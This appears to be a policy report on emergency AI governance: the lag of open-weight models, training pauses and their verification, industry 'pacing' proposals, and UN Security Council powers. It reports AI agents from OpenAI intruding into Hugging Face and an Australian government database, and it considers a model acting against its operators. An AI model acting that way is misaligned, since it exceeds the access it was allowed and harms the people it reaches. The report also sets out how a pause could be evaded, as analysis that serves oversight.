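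Restricting open models would also hurt some defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

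### How much time a suspension buys

Suspending the leading closed models would delay wide access to their capabilities until open models caught up. If an open model matches a closed one a time *L* after the closed model's release, and the suspension begins a time *s* after that release, the delay lasts *L − s*.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap appears to be longer for cybersecurity. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the open model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. A suspension that began on the day of a closed model's release would therefore delay access to its general capabilities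 by about three months, and to its cyber capabilities by six to seven months.

The later a suspension starts, the less time it gains. Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's index, came out on 9 November 2026. If all the leading developers had suspended their models on 5 December, 26 of the 93 days would already have passed, and the remaining 67 would have lasted until about 10 February 2027. For cyber capabilities, the suspension would have gained roughly five to six months.

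Even this estimate may be too high. The 93 days include 29 that passed after Kimi's weights came out. The gap on the day of release was only 64 days, and with that figure the suspension would gain 38 days.

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Every leading closed developer stops at the same time. If only Anthropic stopped, its customers could move to OpenAI that afternoon.
- Open-weight developers carry on at their recent pace and publish what they make.
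- Nobody leaks or steals the weights of a suspended model.
- The test scores track the capability that caused the emergency.

The last assumption is uncertain because estimates vary with the test used. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general capabilities since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimate may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. For cyber capabilities, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Three months and six to seven months are reasonable working figures, but they are not precise enough for week-by-week planning.

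Open developers might speed up if their rivals' customers switched to them during the suspension, or slow down if they had been training on the answers of closed models, a technique called distillation, and could no longer get them. Raschka points out that developers may reach a given score with private models well before the public sees it, so a suspension before release would gain more time than one after it.

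There has been one approximate test of Barry's figure. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, a little under five months later. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. So the head start was somewhat shorter than Barry's figure suggests, though exploit-building is only one cyber skill.

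Defenders used the time well. By early June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, although finding a flaw is only the first step to fixing it. Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does a little, but a month or so is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

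### What a sudden withdrawal would break

Suspending every leading closed model would gain the most time, but it would also do the most damage. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) warns that many services depend on a few model providers, and that a simultaneous failure could bring down systems from banking to healthcare to food distribution. A full suspension would deliberately cause much the same failure. If only one company withdrew its model, customers could switch to another, but the capability would remain widely available.

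A hospital might use a model to summarise patient records or sort incoming messages. Often it would have bought the software from a supplier that chose the model, so the hospital might not know it depended on the model until the software stopped working. Staff could go back to doing the work by hand, but probably not overnight, and not if the hospital no longer employed enough people to do it. Software companies would be less badly affected, but their programmers would work more slowly, and products that call the model would fail until somebody connected them to another one.

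Security teams are the hardest case. In a cyber emergency, a full withdrawal could easily make the emergency worse, because law-abiding defenders would lose the best tools while attackers kept GLM-5.3.

Exemptions would reduce the harm from restricting a system already in use. The simplest approach is to switch off the dangerous capability for everyone except vetted cybersecurity defenders and leave ordinary uses alone, since hospital software, for example, can work without writing exploits. Where that's impossible, returning to an earlier version would at least keep most services running. Exemptions for hospitals and other essential services should also cover their software suppliers, because the suppliers hold the accounts used to access the AI.

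Thirty days' notice would give a hospital time to test a replacement, but it would also give a malicious user time to finish an attack. One option is to stop new sign-ups and block the dangerous capability at once, then give existing customers in essential services several weeks before anything else changes. Developers and customers could also prepare in advance, which is partly what Wilkinson and colleagues mean when they call for shutdown protocols. A hospital that had practised working without its AI model, as hospitals practise for power cuts, would need much less notice.

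This reasoning depends on the danger coming from people misusing the model. If the danger is instead that the model acts against its operators, exempting hospitals and power companies would keep it running where it could do the most harm. A quick withdrawal with few exemptions might then be right despite the disruption, and a replacement from a different developer would be safer than an older model from the same one.

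### Models used only inside a company

A ban on public release would not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because such a ban would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack or the discovery of the cryptographic weaknesses.

A declaration would need to name a company's internal use of its own models. It could recommend that the company let only certain staff use a model, keep full records of what the model does, or run it on machines with no internet connection. For the most dangerous models, it could recommend that the company stop running them. The company could do all of this within days, and the public would lose no service.

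Outsiders would struggle to check any of it, because they can't open an account or send test requests. Verification would require inspectors with access to the company's records and staff, or reports from employees.

A suspension that covered only public access to a model might make matters worse. The company would lose its revenue from customers, but it could use the freed computing power to run the suspended model internally or train a more capable one.

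## Could a declaration pause the training of new AI models?

A declaration could recommend a pause in training, and a company that agreed could stop a run within hours at a cost it could easily bear. Its rivals would find it much harder to confirm that it had stopped. No international body can order a pause today, and the US president has rejected even a slowdown, so a recommendation would depend heavily on companies' willingness to follow it.

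### What a pause would cover

People use the word "pause" for several different measures, and whoever drafted a declaration would have to choose among them.

- **New runs.** Companies would not start any training run above a compute threshold. This is the easiest version to carry out, because nobody has a half-trained model to deal with.
- **Runs in progress.** Companies would also stop the large runs they had already started.
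- **Further training of finished models.** After the long first stage, called pretraining, developers train a model further to improve particular skills or to make it refuse harmful requests. This usually takes less compute, but it can add a good deal of capability.
- **Research experiments.** Companies do many small runs to find better training methods. A pause on these would slow the research behind future models, but small runs are easy to hide and hard to tell from ordinary computer science.

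An emergency pause would probably need to cover both new training runs and those already in progress. If it covered only new ones, any company that heard a declaration was coming would have a good reason to start early. Whether to pause further training of existing models is harder to decide, because developers also use it to fix faults, and a blanket ban could leave a dangerous model unrepaired.

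### The steps of a pause

1. **Name the runs.** The declaring body often wouldn't know which runs existed, so it would have to set a rule, such as "every run that will exceed 10^26 FLOP", and ask companies to report the runs that fit it.
2. **Save a checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a copy of the half-trained model with everything needed to continue training it. Developers save them routinely because chips fail during long runs, so a company would lose little work by stopping. But a model that is 90% trained may be nearly as capable as the finished one, so the company would have to guard the checkpoint and agree not to use it.
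3. **Stop the chips or give them other work.**
4. **Confirm the stop.** Somebody whom the other companies and governments trust has to check it.
5. **Set conditions for resuming.** These could be a date, a test result or an outside body's approval. Companies would agree more readily if they knew the conditions before they stopped.

### What a 30-day pause would cost

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 chips would take about 58 days if each chip delivered 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is roughly what Nvidia's widely used H100 achieves in practice. That is 5 million seconds at a combined 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 69 million chip-hours. If the company paused for 30 days and left the chips idle, it would lose 50,000 × 24 × 30 = 36 million chip-hours, which would add roughly half to the computing bill.

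Each dollar of hourly rent per chip adds $36 million to the cost of the month-long pause. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the pause would cost $72 million, and at $4 it would cost $144 million. The chips' purchase price gives a rough minimum. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. Spread over four years of constant use, that is about 89 cents an hour. At that rate, the pause would cost about $32 million, excluding electricity, buildings and staff.

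The leading companies can afford any of these sums. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Losing a month of training matters more to them, because the new model earns nothing in that time and any rival that keeps training gains 30 days on them.

The pause costs the company less if it is allowed to use the chips for other work, such as answering customers' requests. Suppose it can use four fifths of the chips for work worth three quarters of their rent. It then loses 40% of the chips' rental value, equivalent to 14.4 million idle chip-hours, or $29 million at $2 an hour.

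But those chips can perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. If the declaration banned only runs above 10^24 FLOP, the company could do about fifty runs just under the limit and use what it learned to improve the paused model. It could also use the chips to run AI agents that do AI research. Such a pause would be cheap partly because it would stop very little. A better rule would let the company use the chips to serve existing models to outside customers, but bar all training and AI research on them.

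### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards it, possibly for decades. They drafted a permanent treaty rather than an emergency power, but an emergency body could borrow parts of it.

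The main rules depend on the size of the run:

- States ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of a finished model above 10^23.
- Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state sends a new international agency the training code and an estimate of the compute. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can give itself more time.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.
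- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, together outside a monitored facility.

If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause in that run, or in a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. This power matters only for fairly small runs, because the draft already bans larger ones unless the treaty's governing council grants an exemption, for example for medical technology. An emergency body would need a very similar power over the largest runs, which no treaty bans today.

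The thresholds are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so training it again would use about four times the limit. The next table shows how long it would take to reach various FLOP totals, assuming the same useful speed per chip as before.

| Total compute | 50,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 8 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 14 hours | 5 years |
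| 10^25 FLOP | 6 days | 50 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 58 days | 495 years |

A group of 16 chips is tolerable because it would need five years to reach the banned amount of training computation. A large data centre could reach it overnight, so inspectors would need to monitor it continuously rather than visit once a month.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, then adding the restrictions in stages.

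### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) focus on hardware in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Most of them are independent researchers, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines three kinds of control. Chips would have built-in limits, such as a cap on total FLOP or a licence they need to keep working. A global registry would track chips from factory to buyer, and sellers would check who their customers were. Export controls and production quotas would provide the legal basis.

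With licensed chips, a pause would no longer depend on the owner's cooperation, because the authority could decline to renew the licence. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready, especially those that require hardware changes, and most of the millions of chips already in data centres would lack them. In an emergency in the next year or two, governments would have to rely on tracking and law.

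The proposal favours compute over tests of dangerous capabilities as the trigger for a pause. A company can estimate a run's compute before it starts, whereas testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often use 10^25 FLOP as a limit for a single run and 10^20 FLOP per second as a limit for a cluster. The 50,000-chip cluster would pass the single-run limit in six days but would never reach the cluster limit, because its theoretical peak speed is about 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

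### Checking that a run has stopped

An inspector could fairly easily confirm that a cluster is idle. At full load, 50,000 H100s draw about 35 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the drop would show on the electricity meter. Letting the chips do other work makes a pause cheap, but it also removes this check, which is the simplest way to verify a pause, because busy chips use a lot of power whatever they are doing.

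Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues would have them start by distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model). Network traffic is a good clue, because thousands of chips constantly exchange results in a big training run, while chips that serve customers work in smaller groups and receive a stream of outside requests. Inspectors would at first need regular physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could report their use, but engineers still have to develop these devices.

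A company could also give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the run resumed, the inspectors could confirm that it started from the same file. But the fingerprint wouldn't show whether the company had copied the checkpoint to another site and continued training there.

Inspectors would therefore need to know about every large cluster the company owned or rented, which is the hardest part. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, short-notice inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

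No emergency body could set all this up in a week. In the short run, the best people to verify a pause would probably be outsiders who already work inside the companies. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If their agreements allowed it, such people could confirm within a day that a known training run had stopped. The Chinese government might not believe them, though, and they could easily miss a run that the company was hiding.

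### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 10^26 FLOP today, and the ban would no longer prevent what its drafters meant it to prevent.

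Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The average pace may also be rising. According to ABC News, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. If training methods also began improving twice as fast, the four years would shrink to two.

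If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, it falls by only about 9% in 30 days, which hardly matters in a short emergency. The danger is that governments agree on a compute threshold now and first use it in 2030 without having updated it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly and lower it when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. Scher and colleagues go much further and would restrict research that reduces the compute needed, partly by interviewing the researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

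A company or government could also use distributed training, spreading one run over many sites that are each too small to attract attention. About 60 groups of 16 chips could complete 10^24 FLOP in a month if they lost no speed by working far apart, and they would cost about $30 million at the 2025 price. In practice they would lose a lot of speed, because links between cities are much slower than links inside a building. But researchers have found ways to train with less frequent exchanges of data, so slow links are less of an obstacle than they used to be.

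A limit on the size of each site therefore isn't enough. The rules would have to add up all the compute that goes into one model, wherever and whenever the developer uses it. Otherwise a developer could also stop a run just under the threshold and call the rest "further training", which is presumably why the MIRI draft sets a separate limit on further training.

### The proposal to "pace the frontier"

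In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face hack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

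His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

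Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He asked only that companies take enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

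Several rivals agreed within hours, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would press for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). An emergency body would need approaches almost exactly like these.

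Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed the slowdown, arguing that competition would push companies to make their models safe, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). President Trump objected because of national rivalry, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He then called the risks a hoax and himself a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). His opposition mattered most because the second step of the plan needs the government's help.

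Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This is a fair objection to a slowdown designed by the leading companies, and one of the better arguments for giving the decision to a national or international public body.

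The US government has since preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is more favorable, noting that the accord recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. It also praises the White House for moves to set up an incident hotline with China.

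In the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Parekh reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

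Amodei also asked Congress to let regulators block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. CyberScoop reports that he prefers this to limiting the compute available for research, because it rewards companies for building safer technology, and that he suggested a federal AI centre could decide when a pause was warranted. Such a law would give the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, a legal means of acting on an international recommendation to pause training.

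Anthropic's six-week delay is the best recent example of a training pause, although it covers only one company, which set its own terms. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also nearly half of the closed models' 93-day lead over the best open-weight model. Investors didn't seem concerned, since the share price rose 15.9% that day.

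Others wanted more than a delay. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that AI safety researchers and campaigners, once the company's closest allies, were increasingly criticising it when it made the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". The delay has not obviously slowed other developers. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models a day before the announcement.

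### The arguments against a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits the world would lose. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This is a powerful argument against a halt of several decades, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful capabilities. They reply that people could keep using today's models and that developers could still build specialised ones, for example for medicine. The argument is much weaker against a 30-day pause, which would delay the benefits by about a month.

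A pause also gives an advantage to anyone who ignores it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic has concluded that a real pause would require leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify each other's compliance, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

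The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers one reply, arguing that slowing American companies would also slow China because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This is plausible over a year or more but would make little difference in a month. A better reply for an emergency is that a short pause limits the reward for cheating. A company that trains secretly through a 30-day pause gains about 30 days on its honest rivals, a useful lead but unlikely to decide the race. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would be worth having ready before any emergency.

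Another problem, for a pause of any length, is that nobody has agreed on when it should end.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and experts agree that the methods work. Reasonable people could disagree for decades about whether these conditions had been met. An emergency pause could have a narrower test tied to the danger that caused it. After a cyber emergency, for example, training might resume once software makers had released the critical fixes and outside testers had failed to break the new safeguards. The pause should also lapse on a fixed date unless the declaring body renews it, as WHO's temporary recommendations do.

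Even if everyone obeys a pause, it may delay training by less than its full length, because companies can keep buying chips. Suppose a 30-day pause stops the 58-day run halfway, and the company has 50% more chips when it resumes. It could finish the remaining 29 days of training in about 19, making up about ten of the 30 days it lost. A declaration could prevent this by asking companies to resume with no more chips than they had when they stopped.

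Timing may be the most serious difficulty. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop training before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards they would have to control how people use it as well. They say the same about models that can substantially automate AI research. Emergency declarations usually follow an event, so a pause would probably come after somebody had trained the model that caused the alarm. If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development, a pause would also have to limit the research companies do with their existing models.

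## Could any existing international body make the measures binding?

The UN Security Council is the only existing body that could bind almost every country to AI emergency measures. Its powers probably cover a pause in training or an order to stop running a dangerous model. But any of its five permanent members can block a decision, and the United States has told the Council that it rejects international controls on AI. The Council is therefore much more likely to recommend measures than to order them. The other UN bodies with a role in AI can only study the issue, convene discussions or give advice.

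### How the Council binds states

The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's fifteen members for two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) sit permanently. The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to the peace. In an AI emergency the Council could use them in this order:

1. **Find a threat.** Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Its other Chapter VII powers depend on that finding.
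2. **Stop the situation getting worse.** Under Article 40, the Council can call for provisional measures that leave everyone's legal rights as they were. A 30-day pause in training would fit this description well. The Council relied on Articles 39 and 40 in 1987 when it demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq. Lawyers disagree about whether a call under Article 40 is binding on its own, so a careful drafter would rely on Article 41 as well.
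3. **Order measures short of force.** Article 41 lists examples, including the complete or partial interruption of economic relations and of "means of communication". For AI, these could mean stopping chip sales to a country or cutting a data centre's network links. The list is not complete. The Council used Article 41 to create the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, although the article does not mention courts, and the tribunal's appeal judges upheld this in 1995. A suspension of training could fit in the same way.
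4. **Rely on the duty to comply.** Under Article 25, all 193 UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, including members that had no vote on them.
5. **Override other treaties.** Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other international agreement, so a government could not refuse by pointing to a trade treaty.

The UN Charter generally keeps the UN out of domestic matters, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. That exception would cover such measures even though a government might object that training inside its own borders is a domestic matter.

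Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive Security Council decision needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a measure can abstain without blocking it. The veto covers the finding of a threat as well as the measures, but it doesn't cover procedural questions such as the agenda. Nine members can therefore force a discussion of an AI emergency that a permanent member would prefer to avoid.

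### A danger without an aggressor

The Charter's drafters were thinking mainly of armies, but an AI danger may begin with a mistake in a company's laboratory. On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) dates the intrusion to June. OpenAI is an American company and Australia is a US ally, and apparently neither government intended the intrusion.

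Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can act on a threat to the peace even if there is no aggressor. It has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly since the end of the Cold War. In January 1992 it declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could threaten peace and security.

The best precedent is resolution 2177 of September 2014, in which the UN Security Council unanimously found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, even though nobody had started it on purpose. The Council reasoned that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and could lead to unrest and worsen security.

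An AI incident that shut down hospitals or power grids in several countries would fit this reasoning well. A dangerous discovery inside a laboratory would fit less easily, because it would not yet have harmed anyone. Still, the Council can act on a threat before it causes harm, and the Charter's text gives it broad discretion.

After finding that Ebola threatened the peace, the Security Council called on states to lift travel restrictions and urged them to follow WHO's temporary recommendations. It could have tried to make those recommendations binding, but it didn't cite Chapter VII or order anything. A finding that AI threatens the peace could easily lead only to similar nonbinding requests.

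The Security Council did worse on COVID-19. It adopted its first resolution on the pandemic on 1 July 2020, five months after WHO declared an emergency, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention WHO. The resolution called the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace, which falls short of an Article 39 finding. The same two governments would have to agree on an AI emergency, in which they would have much more at stake.

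Few legal scholars would be surprised if the Council classed a severe AI incident as a threat, but the Council has not prepared for that decision. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a 2026 study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the implications of AI for Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". According to the study, the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and conduct it can trace to them, while AI-related conflict often involves private companies and systems that outsiders can't easily observe.

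Tracing an attack to a government is especially difficult. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that holding a state responsible for a cyber operation requires identifying the people behind it and showing that the state controlled, funded or supported them, or at least knew about the activity and tolerated it. An Article 39 finding could avoid this problem, because the Council can call a situation a threat without blaming anyone. It could then address its measures to every country where the model runs.

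The Council would still need to understand the danger. The Center on International Cooperation found that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI and no systematic way to use the UN's new scientific bodies. In an emergency, the United States could consult agencies that test unreleased models, while many elected members would have to trust either the Americans or the company involved. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, recommends an informal expert group on technology. Such a group would cost little and would be most useful if it started work before an emergency.

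### Whether the Council can make rules for everyone

A pause in training would have to apply in every country, or companies could move their training runs to one that had not joined. For most of its history, the UN Security Council responded to particular crises with orders such as an embargo on one country. Its power to impose general duties, such as a pause in training, is newer and more controversial.

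The first clear example came 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In resolution 1373, the Council ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. The order had no end date and wasn't limited to those attacks. In April 2004, in resolution 1540, the Council ordered all states to adopt laws that stop non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control related materials, including their export.

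Several governments objected in the debate before resolution 1540. India was concerned that the Council was taking on legislative powers, and Pakistan argued that fifteen states could not legislate for the world. A state normally takes on such duties only by joining a treaty, whose text it can negotiate first. Pakistan also objected to the Council's make-up because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons.

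Scholars also disagreed about whether the Council could legislate. Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that it had exceeded its powers in resolution 1373, because the Charter lets it respond only to specific threats and the resolution was a general law. Stefan Talmon accepted in 2005 that the Council could legislate within limits, including that the duties it imposed be proportionate to the threat. Practice has mostly favoured Talmon's view. Both resolutions passed unanimously, and nearly every state has since reported to the committees that monitor them.

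A 30-day suspension after a specific incident would be easier to defend than either resolution because it would be temporary and tied to one danger. A permanent worldwide limit on compute would be closer to ordinary legislation, and the earlier objections would apply more strongly.

A training pause would, however, be much harder to get through the Security Council than Resolution 1540 was. That resolution placed little burden on the nuclear powers, because it restricted groups that they already wanted to restrict. A pause would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, and either government could veto it.

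Security Council Resolution 1540 may already create a binding duty covering one AI danger, because it requires governments to outlaw helping non-state groups develop biological weapons, whatever tools the helper uses. A government that knowingly let a company sell AI help for that purpose would struggle to argue that it had complied. The resolution doesn't clearly require governments to test models or make developers install safeguards, so a short follow-up resolution could usefully add those duties.

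### One clause in two versions

Whether a resolution binds states depends heavily on its wording. Suppose the Council wants to suspend the largest training runs. A binding clause might read:

> *Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter*, the Security Council *decides* that for 30 days all States shall prevent anyone within their jurisdiction from starting or continuing a training run that will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

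A weaker version would change only a few words:

> The Security Council *calls upon* all States, for 30 days, to prevent anyone within their jurisdiction from starting or continuing a training run that will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

Under the first version, a government that let such a run continue would breach the Charter, even if it had voted against the resolution or wasn't on the Council. If national law gave it no power to stop the company, it would have to find or create that power. Under the second version, a government could normally let the run continue without breaking any rule.

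Whether a UN Security Council resolution is binding depends on more than the verb it uses. Under the leading test, from the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, a reader must consider the resolution's terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked, and any other relevant circumstances.

The Court applied this test to a paragraph in which the Council "calls upon" states to avoid certain dealings with South Africa. It found the paragraph binding, even though the Council had not mentioned Chapter VII. "Calls upon" can therefore create a duty in some contexts, but lawyers usually read it as a recommendation.

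The first AI clause clearly passes the test because it refers to Chapter VII and uses "decides" and "shall". The second would probably count as a recommendation, but a lawyer could argue that it was binding if the Council had also found a threat to the peace and most members had said during the debate that they expected compliance. A government that wanted to avoid a duty to comply would be wise to say before the vote that it regarded the text as advice.

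States sometimes disagree about whether a UN Security Council resolution is binding. In March 2024 the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan. The United States abstained and called the resolution non-binding, but other members disagreed. In an AI emergency, a company's lawyers would exploit any such doubt, so the Council would do better to state plainly in the resolution which paragraphs are binding.

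A permanent member of the Security Council can veto a binding resolution or one that only "calls upon" states to act, but it is more likely to abstain on the second because it accepts no duty by letting the text pass.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its presidency of the Council in September 2026 to call a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face.

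According to Xinhua, Amodei asked states to make narrow agreements that everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked them to build systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying each other's commitments, and to adopt common standards for testing models, with a system for notifying each other of incidents that matter for global security.

Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also asked for secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about new threats. He told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe.

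Bengio criticized the companies most strongly. He rejected their claim that competition traps them in a race. He told ambassadors that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and that "they can". Stanciuc reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. Xinhua adds that he wanted both a shared incident-reporting system and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did.

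Most of these requests concern standards, testing and reporting, which governments could agree on without Chapter VII. Bengio's licences come closest to an emergency power, because an authority that grants a licence can usually suspend it. But the authority would need a legal basis in each country, and the Council has no experience running a similar body.

The United States was the clearest opponent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The US had already taken this position a year earlier, when its representative told the Council that his government "totally" rejected centralised international control of AI (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*). President Trump repeated the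 point the day before the 2026 meeting (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

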